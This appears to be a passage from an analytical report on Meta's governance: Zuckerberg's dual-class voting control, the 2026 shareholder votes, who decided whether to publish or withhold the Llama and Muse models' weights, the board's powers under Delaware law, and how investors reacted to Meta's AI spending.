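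They may find it harder to win this time because Delaware changed its corporate law in March 2025, after complaints from companies with controlling shareholders. A deal that benefits a controlling shareholder is now generally safe from such lawsuits if a properly informed committee of independent directors approves it in good faith. Before the change, companies usually also needed the approval of outside shareholders to get the strongest protection.

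### The votes of May 2026

At the annual meeting on 27 May 2026, shareholders voted on a proposal to give every share one vote. Meta's *Form 8-K* (2026) records 1,312,681,056 votes for the proposal and 3,647,675,248 against, so it failed with about 26% support.

Meta does not publish the votes of each class separately, but the outside shareholders' vote can be estimated. The 342,307,492 Class B shares at the meeting carried 3,423,074,920 votes. If all of those were against the proposal, only 224,600,328 of the votes against came from Class A, and the 1,312,681,056 votes in favour were about 85% of the outside votes.

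The same method works for the other results. These estimates assume that every Class B vote followed the board's recommendation, and they leave out abstentions:

| Question | All votes in favour | Estimated outside votes in favour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Re-elect Mark Zuckerberg | 94% | 79% |
| Re-elect John Elkann | 83% | 44% |
| Hold a vote on executive pay every year | 27% | 87% |
| Give each share one vote | 26% | 85% |
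| Publish results by share class | 20% | 65% |
| Report on the use of data in AI | 10% | 33% |
| Assess the data risks of AI chatbots | 7% | 21% |

The assumption is very likely right. Other people hold so few Class B shares that their votes could not change the 85% by even half a percentage point, so that figure depends almost entirely on how Zuckerberg voted. He cannot have cast most of his votes for the proposal, because there were not enough Class A votes to account for the opposition. He could have split his votes or abstained with some, but he had no obvious reason to.

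A more important limitation is that many outside shareholders did not vote. About 438 million Class A shares were absent from the meeting. Stockbrokers represented another 213 million but could not vote them on contested questions because the owners had given no instructions. Even with the unvoted shares counted in the total, holders of about 60% of Class A shares voted for equal voting rights.

About 79% of the outside shareholders' votes were for Zuckerberg's re-election (4,650,180,275 votes for and 318,496,811 withheld, before subtracting the Class B votes). Since 85% were also for ending his extra votes, at least 64% must have come from shareholders who supported both. They seem to have been content with him as a director but wanted to be able to remove him.

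Outside shareholders were much less content with Elkann, the chief executive of the Italian holding company Exor, who would not have won a majority on their votes alone. He attended at least 70% of his meetings in 2025, but less than the 75% that many investment funds expect. Dana White attended about as often, yet got an estimated 72% of the outside vote. Elkann also sat on the committee that handles pay, nominations and the share structure, and its other three members all did worse than most of the board. Some investors probably voted against them to object to the committee's decisions. With Zuckerberg's votes, all four kept their seats comfortably.

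### The arguments over the structure

The pension plan of NorthStar Asset Management, an investment firm, proposed the change to one vote per share. It wanted the board to phase out the extra votes over about seven years, the period recommended by the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large pension funds and other investors. The pension plan argued that Zuckerberg's control had let governance failures go uncorrected. Its examples included a $190 million settlement in November 2025 with shareholders who accused directors of failing to protect users' privacy, more than $2 billion in regulatory fines in 2022, and a $214 billion fall in Meta's market value in October 2025 over its spending on AI. The plan put support for the same idea among outside shareholders at 88% in 2025.

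These examples do not show what the dual-class structure contributed, because companies where every share has one vote also pay large fines and lose market value. A fall in the share price shows that investors disliked Meta's spending, but they may have been wrong. The proposal's argument about accountability is stronger, because the people who own 86% of the company cannot make Zuckerberg change his decisions, whether or not those decisions are good.

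Meta's board replied that the structure lets managers focus on the long term, and cited unnamed studies in which companies with several share classes performed well. Meta's share price gives this argument some support. The shares listed at $38 and fell as low as $17.55, but had reached $796.25 by March 2026. However, research tends to find that any advantage of dual-class shares fades as a company ages, and Meta has been listed for fourteen years. This finding supports a limit of several years, as NorthStar requested, more than it supports permanent control.

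The board also argued that its independent directors protect everyone's interests. It pointed to its lead independent director, Robert Kimmitt, who can call board meetings and add items to the agenda without Zuckerberg's agreement. Kimmitt can use these powers to speak for outside shareholders, but they cannot make sure that he does, because Zuckerberg's votes decide whether Kimmitt keeps his seat.

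The Illinois state treasurer and a fund run by the investment firm Schroders asked for a much smaller change, which was for Meta to publish the vote results for each class of shares. The board called this unnecessary because Zuckerberg's holdings are public, and said few comparable companies do it. Anyone can make the estimates above, but publishing the exact figures would take Meta almost no effort and would prevent the company from presenting a result like the 26% as the view of its shareholders in general.

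Even if a majority had voted for giving all shares equal votes, the board would only have had to consider the request. Making the change would require amending Meta's charter, which needs a separate majority of the Class B shares. As long as Zuckerberg or his heirs hold most of those shares, the unequal voting structure can end only with their consent.

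## Who decided on each release, and what could the board do?

Zuckerberg decided to open Llama 2 in 2023, according to Goldman's account, which draws on interviews with executives who took part. For most of Meta's other releases, outsiders know who argued for a policy or announced it, but not who made the final decision. Published accounts hardly mention Meta's board, although Delaware law puts the board in charge of the company's business.

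### The evidence for each decision

The debate over Llama 2 is the best documented, because LeCun and Clegg both spoke to Goldman about it on the record in 2024. Both men still worked for Zuckerberg and had reason to credit him with a decision that had turned out well, but they are unlikely to have invented weekly calls that their colleagues could have denied.

Much less is publicly known about the decision on Llama 1. The New York Times' anonymous sources described the argument between Meta's researchers and its legal and policy teams, but did not say who chose the compromise of giving access only to researchers.

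Court papers show part of how another dispute over Llama reached Zuckerberg. In July 2023 the novelist Richard Kadrey and other authors sued Meta in California for training its models on their books. Internal messages from the case, *Kadrey v. Meta*, became public in January 2025. According to one of them, the generative AI team had approval to train Llama 3 on LibGen, a huge online library of pirated books, after an "escalation to MZ", meaning Zuckerberg. The team had agreed to some precautions, such as removing files clearly marked as pirated, and did not intend to tell the public that it had used the collection.

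Zuckerberg's testimony complicates this account, because he said under oath that he had not really heard of LibGen. He may have approved a general approach without learning the collection's name, he may have forgotten it, or staff may have used his initials loosely for a decision by people close to him. In June 2025 the judge ruled that Meta's training on these authors' books was fair use, so the court never had to settle who had approved what. The messages concern training data and are only indirect evidence about releases, but they suggest that when lawyers and engineers disagreed about a serious risk, they expected the chief executive to resolve it.

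By 2024 Zuckerberg was explaining the release policy himself. His interview with Patel is better evidence that he made the decisions than his letter about open source, because chief executives often announce policies that other people have worked out. Patel asked about models that did not exist yet, and Zuckerberg answered with his own conditions for publishing them, which he could do only if he expected to have the final say.

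Nobody has publicly identified who decided to withhold the image-reading Llama models from Europe. Meta may never have needed a formal decision on Behemoth, since it kept postponing the release.

Wang is a known advocate of Meta's 2026 move to a closed model. The New York Times reported in July 2025 that he and a few senior colleagues had discussed such a change, and that it would need Zuckerberg's approval. According to Notebookcheck, Meta's leaders were still debating whether the next flagship should be closed when they reorganised the AI teams later that summer, and they were also considering licensing other companies' models. Wang was well placed to win the argument. Zuckerberg had recruited him personally, and McKay reported in *Meta Goes All-In on 'Superintelligence' with Scale AI's Alexandr Wang* that all of Meta's AI units now sat in one division that answered directly to Zuckerberg.

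Meta's written rules give the formal decision to Wang. On 8 April 2026, the day it launched Muse Spark, Meta replaced its Frontier AI Framework with what it called a more rigorous version, as it explained in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers catastrophic risks from chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI, the last of which was new. It sets out this procedure for a new model:

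1. Staff write down what they expect the model to be able to do and how Meta plans to deploy it. There are five options, from use inside the company to an open release.
2. They test the model, usually before adding any safety measures. The chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk then assign it a risk level.
3. Staff add safeguards and estimate how much risk remains.
4. The chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk approves the model, asks for more tests or demands more safeguards.

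Another passage in the framework appears to require the chief AI officer's approval in every case. Under the 2025 version, a leadership team made this decision. Wang now both runs the laboratory that builds the models and approves their release, so he is responsible for missed deadlines as well as safety failures. Employees who believe that Meta has broken the framework can report it confidentially to an internal governance office, Wang and the director who works under him. Meta does not list the board as a recipient of these reports, and gives it only general oversight of "product and regulatory compliance".

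The procedure also does not cover how Meta chooses between open and closed release. Staff record the planned form of release at the first step, before anyone has tested the model, and Meta does not explain who makes that plan. Wang can refuse an open release as too dangerous, but even if a model is safe enough to publish, Meta may keep it closed in order to sell it. Meta has published no procedure for that commercial decision. Zuckerberg very likely had the final say in April 2026, since Wang and the division reported to him and he had been discussing the question in public for nine months.

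Meta continued to treat releasing a model and publishing its weights as separate decisions. When it released Muse Spark 1.3 at the start of September, it would not say whether it would publish the weights, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026).

The table shows how strong the evidence is about who decided on each release. The evidence is strong where named participants have described the decision, fair where it rests on press reports or the decider's own statements, and weak where it is mainly guesswork.

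| Decision | Likely decider | Basis | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restrict Llama 1 to researchers, February 2023 | Unknown | Anonymous accounts of the internal argument | Weak |
| Open Llama 2, July 2023 | Zuckerberg | Interviews with named participants | Strong |
| Keep publishing with Llama 3 and 3.1, 2024 | Zuckerberg | His interview and letter | Fair |
| Withhold image-reading models from the EU, 2024 | Unknown | Company statements | Weak |
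| Close Muse Spark, April 2026 | Zuckerberg, with Wang in favour | Press reports, both men's statements, Meta's written rules | Fair |
| Publish Muse Spark Open, October 2026 | Zuckerberg and Wang | Their announcements in August | Fair |
| Keep Muse Wonder and Muse Ember closed, late 2026 | Probably the same two | Wang's general remarks about advanced models | Weak |

### The board's power under Delaware law

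Meta's directors could have made any of these decisions themselves. Under section 141(a) of Delaware's General Corporation Law, a company's business is "managed by or under the direction of" its board. Directors of a large company meet only a few times a year, so they appoint officers and leave nearly all decisions to them. The chief executive's authority over products comes from this delegation, and the board can narrow it. A majority of Meta's directors could vote to require the board's consent before anyone publishes a model's weights. They could also order Meta to publish a model, or dismiss the chief executive for refusing. Zuckerberg could respond to any of these actions by using his shareholder votes to replace the directors.

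Directors also have duties to the company and its shareholders. They must inform themselves before they decide and act in good faith for the company's benefit rather than their own. In practice, shareholders who merely think a decision was a mistake can do little about it in court. This would apply, for example, to a shareholder who believed that Meta had given up billions of dollars by publishing Llama 3.1 when it could have sold access to it.

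The shareholder would first struggle to get the case heard. Meta would have suffered the loss, so the claim would belong to Meta, and its board would normally decide whether to sue. A shareholder can sue on the company's behalf without asking the board only if at least half of the directors, six on a board of twelve, could not judge the request fairly. A director counts towards the six if they gained personally from the decision, face a substantial likelihood of liability for it, or depend on someone in either position.

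The leading case on this test concerned Facebook's own directors. Facebook withdrew its plan for non-voting shares in 2017, after spending more than $20 million defending it in court, and then paid $68.7 million to the lawyers for the shareholders who had challenged it. A pension fund sued to make Zuckerberg and other directors repay the money. In September 2021 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of the case because the fund had not shown that enough of the board was compromised. Zuckerberg had an obvious personal interest in the share plan but has no comparable interest in whether Meta publishes a model, so the same argument would be even harder to make about Llama.

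If the case got past that stage, the court would apply the business judgment rule. Delaware courts presume that directors who made a business decision were informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed that they were serving the company. The court does not ask whether the decision was wise unless the shareholder can overturn that presumption, for example by proving a conflict of interest or gross negligence. Meta had plausible commercial reasons for publishing Llama 3.1 and different ones for withholding Muse Spark, and a judge would probably accept both.

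Courts examine a decision more closely when a controlling shareholder gets something from it that other shareholders do not. This is why Meta's plans for non-voting shares have led to serious lawsuits. But if publishing a model changes Meta's value, Zuckerberg gains or loses the same amount per share as everyone else.

The business judgment rule protects directors only when they have made a decision, and Meta's board may never have made one about openness. If the directors ignored the question, a shareholder would still have to prove a failure of oversight, which is among the hardest claims to win in Delaware. It requires bad faith, such as making no attempt to set up a reporting system or knowingly disregarding signs that the company was breaking the law. Leaving a product decision to the chief executive is ordinary delegation. Meta's charter also protects directors from paying damages for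 carelessness alone.

A shareholder might argue instead that open models harm the rest of the economy, for example by helping criminals attack other companies. James McRitchie, an activist investor, made a broader version of this argument in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*. He pointed out that most Meta shareholders also own shares in hundreds of other companies, and argued that Meta's directors breached their duty to these shareholders by raising Meta's profits in ways that damaged their other investments. Travis Laster, a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, dismissed the claim in April 2024, holding that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that one company, whatever else they own.

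The ruling would defeat a complaint about harm to other companies, unless that harm also hurt Meta through fines, lawsuits or lost customers. It is less useful for predicting the outcome of a case about Meta's own losses, because Laster was deciding whose interests the directors had to serve and did not apply the business judgment rule to a particular product.

Shareholders have a much better chance in court when a company has broken the law, since directors may not knowingly have the company break the law for profit. This is why the privacy lawsuit that settled for $190 million in 2025 survived a motion to dismiss. The shareholders had alleged that directors let Facebook violate an earlier agreement with the Federal Trade Commission.

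AI releases are becoming subject to similar legal duties. A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If Meta released a model in breach of its own framework, shareholders could accuse the directors of tolerating illegal conduct, not just of poor judgement, though they would still have to show that the directors knew about the breach.

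### The directors and their record on AI

Meta's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2026) lists the jobs of the eleven independent directors among its twelve nominees. Patrick Collison, Drew Houston and Tony Xu run Stripe, Dropbox and DoorDash, the technology companies they co-founded. Peggy Alford is chief financial officer of eBay, and Marc Andreessen and Charles Songhurst invest in technology. The others are Elkann of Exor, White of the Ultimate Fighting Championship, the philanthropist John Arnold, the former McKinsey partner Nancy Killefer and the lawyer Robert Kimmitt. Five of the eleven had joined since the start of 2024.

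Several of Meta's directors know the AI field, though none of them runs an AI laboratory. Andreessen's firm has invested in AI developers including OpenAI and the French company Mistral, and has campaigned against restrictions on open models. Before joining the board, Collison and Songhurst belonged to a group of four outsiders that Meta set up in May 2024 to advise its managers on AI. Another member, Nat Friedman, went on to help lead Meta Superintelligence Labs. Directors with this background can understand an argument about model weights, which many boards could not. But Zuckerberg had already sought their advice, and they may be less inclined to challenge him than directors he barely knew.

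The board reorganised its committees in 2025. Its new audit and privacy committee oversees accounting, privacy, and product and regulatory compliance. According to Meta, a new risk and strategy committee looks ahead at the company's biggest strategic questions and weighs how much risk to take. The decision to publish a model could fall to the first committee if the question is whether Meta followed its safety framework, or to the second if the question is whether Meta should give away something it could sell.

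Kimmitt, the lead independent director, described the board's recent work on AI in a letter to shareholders in April 2026. He wrote that the directors had overseen spending on staff and technology, the use of AI in Meta's main business, the development of its most advanced models, the building of data centres and the large transactions that paid for some of this. The letter covered the year of Behemoth's failure, the investment in Scale AI and most of the debate about a closed model, but he did not list openness among the subjects the board had overseen. He also did not name any AI proposal that the board had rejected or changed.

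No public record appears to show Meta's board discussing whether to publish a model's weights. This is weak evidence that it never did, because boards keep their minutes private and Kimmitt was summarising a year in a few paragraphs. The directors could have discussed openness at length when they reviewed the most advanced models. Delaware law lets shareholders inspect some company records if they have a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing, but curiosity about how Meta chose its policy would not qualify. A 2025 change also limited inspections mostly to formal documents.

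### The August 2026 promise

In his essay of 10 August 2026, Zuckerberg wrote that it was not in his own interest, Meta's or the world's for him "or anyone else to be a sole decision-maker on how superintelligence is deployed". He said Meta was therefore setting up a structure that would give the board a larger role. The board would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them. He encouraged other developers to do something similar and thought an industry-wide version would be useful.

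He also rejected the charge that Meta was a special case. "While Meta is a founder-controlled company", he wrote, the chief executives of all the leading laboratories "currently have extensive authority over model releases". This fits what is known about Meta, where Zuckerberg seems to have made each release decision as chief executive. But in June 2025 he had told staff that Meta's corporate structure let it act with more conviction and boldness than others could. Both remarks can be true if chief executives without voting control can also choose a release policy but have to worry more about being dismissed over it.

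The promise reflects a concern about concentrated power that runs through the essay. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg*, he said he was "more worried about centralization than I am about any of the specific risks" that others discussed. His description leaves several points unclear about what he was giving up.

It is unclear who will do the reviewing. Zuckerberg referred to "our independent board of directors", but he chairs that board and is not independent himself, and he did not say whether he would take part. A committee of only the other directors would be a more convincing check. Zuckerberg also gave no start date for the new structure.

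Another question is whether the board can stop a release. It could refuse to approve criteria that it considered too weak, but for individual models Zuckerberg promised only a review. A review before launch could amount to a veto if Meta agreed to wait for the result. A review after launch would be of little use for open weights, since people would already have copies. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that its board's safety committee could delay a release until it was satisfied. Delaware law already lets Meta's directors block any product, so they didn't need a new power. But the promise could make reviews routine. Management would have to bring every model to the board, and a director who had doubts would not have to force the subject onto the agenda.

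The promise gives the board a say over safety, not over openness itself, but directors could influence openness by setting a stricter safety standard for downloadable models than for those that stay on Meta's computers. They could then stop Meta from publishing a model but could not require it to publish one. If the structure had existed in April 2026, directors might have tested Wang's claim that biological risks justified closing Muse Spark, but they would have had no say over a decision to keep it closed for commercial reasons.

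The structure also does not seem to have a firm legal basis. Zuckerberg did not mention a charter for the structure, and Meta does not appear to have published one. Amending the company's own charter would have required a shareholder vote, which he did not propose. The structure is more likely to rest on a board resolution or a new clause in a committee's rules, and a majority of directors can repeal either at an ordinary meeting. Zuckerberg could ask them to repeal it, and if they refused, he has the votes to elect others. He could also leave the structure in place and elect directors who would approve whatever he wanted.

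Backing out would hurt him somewhat, because he made the promise under his own name and critics would quote it. It would hurt him more if Meta had written the board's role into its published safety framework. The California law would then require Meta to follow the procedure for as long as it stayed in the framework. Meta could still remove the board's role, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

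Two months after the essay, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open. Meta said in the announcement that it had evaluated the model under its Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, "covering the most severe risks", and that the model met the thresholds for release. This is the third name Meta has used for such a framework since February 2025. Meta did not mention directors approving those thresholds or reviewing the model. It wrote the announcement for developers, who mostly want to know how to run the model, so the board may have been involved without being mentioned. But this was the first large model whose weights Meta had published since the promise, so it was an obvious occasion to show that the new structure was working.

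Meta has since made a related promise to the American government. On 29 September 2026 Zuckerberg and the heads of other AI companies met President Trump, and six companies signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the agreement has four points about internal controls and outside audits, and calls for an independent committee of each company's board to review internal reports on those controls. Zuckerberg told reporters it was "a start".

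This specifies who will do the work more clearly than the August promise did, because the committee must be independent. But it requires less of the directors, who would review reports on a company's controls rather than approve the criteria for a release. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* supports board oversight but objects that the agreement does not compel any company to adopt it.

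In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, Stan (2026) reports that in December Meta and the other five companies agreed to form an internal safety-monitoring team and hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for technical controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee meet by the same day to review whether they have complied. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

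## Did voting control shield the release decisions from investors?

Zuckerberg's voting control protected him when investors turned against his spending, first on virtual reality and later on AI. It probably did much less to protect his decisions to publish or withhold models, because no large investor appears to have publicly opposed them. But investors may stay quiet when they expect to lose a vote, and their responses to other decisions they disliked can help show whether that happened here.

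### Four possible explanations

Meta's changes of release policy have four plausible explanations, each of which would leave different evidence:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voting control: investors or directors would have stopped Zuckerberg if they could | Influential people objected to a release decision and he went ahead because they could not remove him | Nobody with influence objected |
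| Ordinary authority: any chief executive with a willing board could have done the same | Chief executives without extra votes make similar changes and keep their jobs | Boards elsewhere block or reverse such changes |
| No binding commitment: Meta is an ordinary for-profit company that never obliged itself to publish models | Meta changed its policy without amending its charter or breaking a contract | Someone had an enforceable right to the next model |
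| Competition: rivals' models and prices made each policy attractive in turn | Meta's policy follows its position in the market | Meta changes course while its position stays the same |

Voting control and a chief executive's ordinary authority are the only explanations that conflict, since Zuckerberg either needed his extra votes to make the release decisions or didn't. The lack of a commitment explains why nobody could hold Meta to its earlier policy, but not why Meta wanted a new one. Competition provides that motive, though Zuckerberg still needed the power to change the policy.

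Meta's history supports two of the explanations. Meta broke no contract when it withheld Muse Spark, and its release policy has changed with its market position. Neither fact shows whether Zuckerberg needed his voting control to shield these decisions from investors.

### What investors asked about Llama and Muse

Investors mainly wanted to know how Meta would make money from a model it gave away. Zuckerberg told analysts in April 2023 that Meta, unlike some competitors, did not sell cloud computing and so had less reason to keep its AI software to itself. In February 2024 he raised the subject unprompted on an earnings call, acknowledging that some people wondered how Meta benefited. He made the arguments he would later repeat in his open-source letter, and also said that publishing models helped Meta recruit, because researchers like to work on things other people can use.

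Zuckerberg evidently thought investors needed persuading, and two months later he told Patel that many of them could not understand the policy. That does not necessarily mean they opposed it. Investors who disliked the policy could have written an open letter, put a proposal on the ballot or withheld votes from directors, but no large shareholder appears to have done so over Llama.

In 2024, the investment firm Arjuna Capital submitted a shareholder proposal asking Meta to report on the risks of false information made with generative AI. Two of the ten shareholder proposals in May 2026 were also about AI, specifically data use and chatbots. Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) lists no proposal about publishing or withholding weights.

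Shareholders had to submit proposals for the 2026 ballot by about December 2025, and Meta didn't release Muse Spark until April 2026, so the ballot was not a test of the decision to close the model. But shareholders could have objected to almost three years of open releases, or to the hints since July 2025 that Meta might stop releasing models openly.

Meta held its annual meeting seven weeks after the Muse Spark release. Shareholders asked about spending on virtual reality, a stock split, dividends, share buybacks and whether Meta would rent out its computers, according to Barchart. Barchart's summary includes no question about why Meta had closed its best model. Zuckerberg told the meeting that a cloud business was "definitely on the table" and that outside companies regularly asked to buy access to Meta's models or computing power.

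Shareholders have spoken up on other subjects even though they knew Zuckerberg could outvote them. At that meeting, an estimated 85% of outside votes supported a proposal for equal voting rights that was certain to fail, and pension funds have twice sued over plans for non-voting shares. Shareholders may have kept quiet about model weights because they knew they would lose a vote, but if many had felt strongly, some would probably have said so.

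Investors had little financial reason to feel strongly about Meta's release decisions in 2024. The largest Llama 3.1 model took about 31 million chip-hours to train, which would have cost about $60 million to $90 million at a rental price of $2 to $3 an hour, not counting staff, failed experiments or data. Publishing the model did not add to its training cost. Meta spent about $39 billion on property and equipment that year.

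By publishing its models, Meta gave up possible revenue. OpenAI, the leading seller of such models, took in about $3.7 billion in 2024, just over 2% of Meta's $164.5 billion. Even a business as big as OpenAI's would have added little to Meta's sales, so shareholders had much more reason to worry about the $39 billion in capital spending that year.

By 2026, selling access to models had become a more valuable business, and Meta moved towards it. An investor who cared only about profit would have had no obvious reason to oppose closing Muse Spark. The partial return to openness that August posed little threat to the new business because Meta kept its strongest models closed. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) interprets the release as an attempt to regain momentum and reassure investors that Meta could compete with the leading laboratories. If so, Zuckerberg was using the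 release to win investors over and did not need protection from them.

This argument is weakest for the period from 2023 to 2025. If Llama had become the best model in the industry, as Zuckerberg predicted, investors might have rebelled against giving it away. His voting control protected him against that possibility, so he may have felt freer to make a long-term bet on openness, even though he never had to use his votes to defend it.

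### How the share price moved

Meta's share price moved by less than 2% on the days when the company released Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. If investors had thought that publishing Llama was a serious mistake, the price should have fallen when they learned of it. The price reflects the opinions of everyone who trades the shares, including people who would never write to the company.

This rules out only a very large effect. Meta was worth about $1.3 trillion in April 2024, so a 2% move was about $25 billion, and its shares often move that much for no clear reason. If a release had added or destroyed $5 billion of value, the change would have been too small to detect. Press reports had also led investors to expect Llama 2, so some of the reaction may have come before its release.

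The biggest moves came after quarterly results:

| Trading day | What investors had just learned | Change in share price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 27 October 2022 | Costs would rise sharply in 2023, partly for virtual reality | −25% |
| 2 February 2023 | Costs would rise less than planned, and Meta would buy back another $40 billion of shares | +23% |
| 2 February 2024 | Profits had tripled, and Meta would pay its first dividend; Zuckerberg defended open models | +20% |
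| 25 April 2024 | AI spending would rise, and profits from it would take years | −11% |
| 31 July 2025 | Sales had grown 22%; Zuckerberg said Meta would be careful about what it open-sourced | +11% |
| 30 October 2025 | AI spending would grow again in 2026, and a tax charge had cut profit | −11% |
| 29 January 2026 | Sales had grown 24%, and capital spending could reach $135 billion in 2026 | +10% |

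Zuckerberg defended openness before one of the large rises in Meta's share price and questioned it before another. Investors were reacting mainly to profits each time, so the rises do not show that they liked both positions, but neither position seems to have alarmed them enough to outweigh good results. The shares fell in April 2024, a week after the Llama 3 release, but the news then was also financial, about how much Meta would spend.

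### The revolt of 2022

Investors turned against Zuckerberg in 2022 over the metaverse, his plan for shared virtual worlds that people would enter through headsets. He had renamed the company after it in October 2021. In July 2022, Meta reported its first fall in quarterly revenue since going public, and by late October its shares had lost more than 60% of their value since the start of the year.

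On 24 October Brad Gerstner, who runs the investment firm Altimeter Capital, published an open letter to Zuckerberg and the board. Botros (2022) reports in *Less metaverse and more layoffs* that Gerstner accused Meta of having "too many people, too many ideas, too little urgency". He described an investment of more than $100 billion in an unknown future as "super-sized and terrifying". He still wanted Meta to continue its long-term investment in AI that would improve its existing products.

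Altimeter had 2.5 million shares, which Tech Newsday's *Altimeter wants Meta to cut spending and jobs* (2022) puts at 0.1% of the company. At most large companies, a small investor with a good argument can still threaten management by nominating its own board candidates and persuading the big funds to vote for them. Because Zuckerberg had voting control, Gerstner could not threaten him that way, and his letter offered only advice.

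Two days later, Zuckerberg appeared to ignore it. Meta forecast costs of $96 billion to $101 billion for 2023 and said its losses on virtual reality would grow. He told analysts that patient investors would be rewarded and that the workforce would end 2023 about the same size or slightly smaller. Meta's shares fell by a quarter the next day.

Thirteen days after that fall, Meta dismissed 11,000 people, 13% of its staff. It announced another 10,000 job cuts in March 2023, in what Zuckerberg called a year of efficiency. By the end of that year, Meta had met one of Gerstner's three requests, had come close to meeting another, and had gone the opposite way on the metaverse:

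| What Gerstner asked for | What Meta did |
| --- | --- |
| Cut staff costs by at least 20% | Reduced its workforce by 22% during 2023 |
| Cut capital spending by at least $5 billion a year, to $25 billion | Spent about $28 billion in 2023, down from $32 billion in 2022, then about $39 billion in 2024 |
| Limit metaverse spending to $5 billion a year | Lost about $16 billion in 2023 on Reality Labs, the division that makes headsets and smart glasses, up from about $14 billion in 2022 |

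Gerstner had aimed to double Meta's annual free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, to $40 billion. It reached about $43 billion in 2023, and the shares more than tripled from their price after the October fall.

Gerstner's letter does not fully explain the cuts. According to Botros, Meta was already considering layoffs when Gerstner wrote it, and with revenue falling, the company might well have cut jobs anyway. But only two weeks before the first dismissals, Zuckerberg had told analysts to expect a stable workforce, so the collapse in the share price probably changed his mind about how much to cut and how soon.

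The low share price hurt Zuckerberg even though investors could not outvote him. Meta pays its engineers partly in shares, so the low price had cut their pay, and they could earn more elsewhere. Zuckerberg had lost more than $70 billion since the company changed its name. He could have accepted these costs, as he did on the metaverse, because his voting control let him choose which complaints to act on.

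Meta released Llama 1 in February 2023, between the two rounds of job cuts. This was when investors had the most influence over Zuckerberg, and so the best chance of getting him to stop spending on AI research. But Gerstner, the best-known critic, had asked him to continue that spending.

### The spending on AI

Investors became less tolerant of AI spending as it grew. In October 2025 Meta expected to invest up to $72 billion that year, and said spending growth in 2026 would be "notably larger". ETCentric's *Meta Reports Sales Increase, Record Revenue of $51.2 Billion* notes that the 2026 total could reach $100 billion. Zuckerberg told analysts, "We want to make sure we're not underinvesting," as quoted in Bloomberg's *Meta's 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors* (2025).

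The 11% fall that followed was the steepest in a day since October 2022, according to Newser's *Meta Stock Plunges After Tax Hit Hammers Earnings* (2025). The spending plans are more likely to have caused most of the fall than the $16 billion tax charge, which reduced earnings to $1.05 a share when analysts had expected $6.72. Investors usually look past a one-time charge, and without this one Meta would have earned $7.25 a share, more than analysts expected.

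Zuckerberg did not retreat this time. After spending $26.3 billion on share buybacks in 2025, Meta stopped, and by October 2026 it had bought none for four quarters. Susan Li, the chief financial officer, told the 2026 annual meeting that AI investment was the best use of the money. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Meta's capital spending rose to $34.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, from $19.4 billion a year earlier, and that its free cash flow fell to minus $2.1 billion.

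Zuckerberg's votes removed any risk that angry investors would replace him, but he might have kept his job without voting control. Meta's spending plans for 2026 were part of an industry-wide boom. Gerut cites an estimate by Melissa Otto of S&P Global that technology companies' capital spending on infrastructure would almost double to $790 billion in 2026. Meta's forecast of $135 billion to $145 billion was less than a fifth of that. Microsoft and Amazon, which give every share one vote, also increased their spending steeply. Because competitors were doing the same, Zuckerberg's plans were easier to defend than the tens of billions of dollars he had spent on virtual worlds almost alone.

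Investors' opinions also changed with the results. They had accepted an even larger spending plan in January 2026, when sales were growing quickly. In October, after Meta reported 26% revenue growth, the shares rose more than 4% in evening trading before the gain shrank to 2%. MarketWatch's *Meta's stock rises as investors glimpse an opportunity* (2026) attributed investors' interest partly to the Muse personal assistant. More than a quarter of its users shopped with it, and their average purchase exceeded $200. Investors could see how Meta could make money from that without having access to the weights or an opinion on who else should have it.

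Zuckerberg has begun to cut back on virtual reality. He told the annual meeting that the virtual reality division's losses in 2026 would be similar to those in 2025, about $19 billion, and would then gradually shrink. In October Meta said it would move some of the division's money to AI. The cuts came four years after Gerstner's letter, and Zuckerberg was making room for another expensive project, so they were hardly a victory for investors who wanted him to spend less.

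### When Meta needed investors' money

Even a founder who has most of the votes and can ignore shareholders' advice cannot make anyone buy new shares. In May 2026 Meta's managers showed the board forecasts in which the company needed to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, perhaps starting that autumn. Rijo reports that Zuckerberg told a committee of directors he would not support a large share sale that reduced his voting power.

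The result was the plan for non-voting Class C shares, which took eight months and 33 committee meetings to negotiate. The talks were so contentious that the committee's members, Xu, Kimmitt and Songhurst, discussed resigning if they could not reach an agreement, according to Gerut. Xu had told the board that he was a friend of Zuckerberg's but that this would not affect his judgement.

The terms let Zuckerberg freely sell only 20% of the Class C shares he receives. To sell any of the rest, he must sell or convert an equal number of his voting shares. Based on the April share count, he would receive about 342 million Class C shares and could sell about 68 million of them freely. Because issuing one new share for every old one should roughly halve the price, those 68 million shares would be worth about $20 billion, more than the $12 billion he might owe in California's wealth tax. He could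 sell between half and three-fifths of his Class C shares in total before he lost his majority of the votes under the matching rule.

Other shareholders had no vote on the plan. Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026) states that companies holding Zuckerberg's shares approved it in writing on 20 October, with 56.1% of the votes. The plan takes effect on 19 January 2027.

The influence of Zuckerberg's voting control on Meta's financing is well documented. Meta needed money for AI, and selling ordinary shares might have been the cheapest or simplest way to raise it, but Zuckerberg refused to accept a large sale of them. Directors then spent most of a year designing an alternative. There is no similar record of anyone having to work around his votes to publish or close a model.

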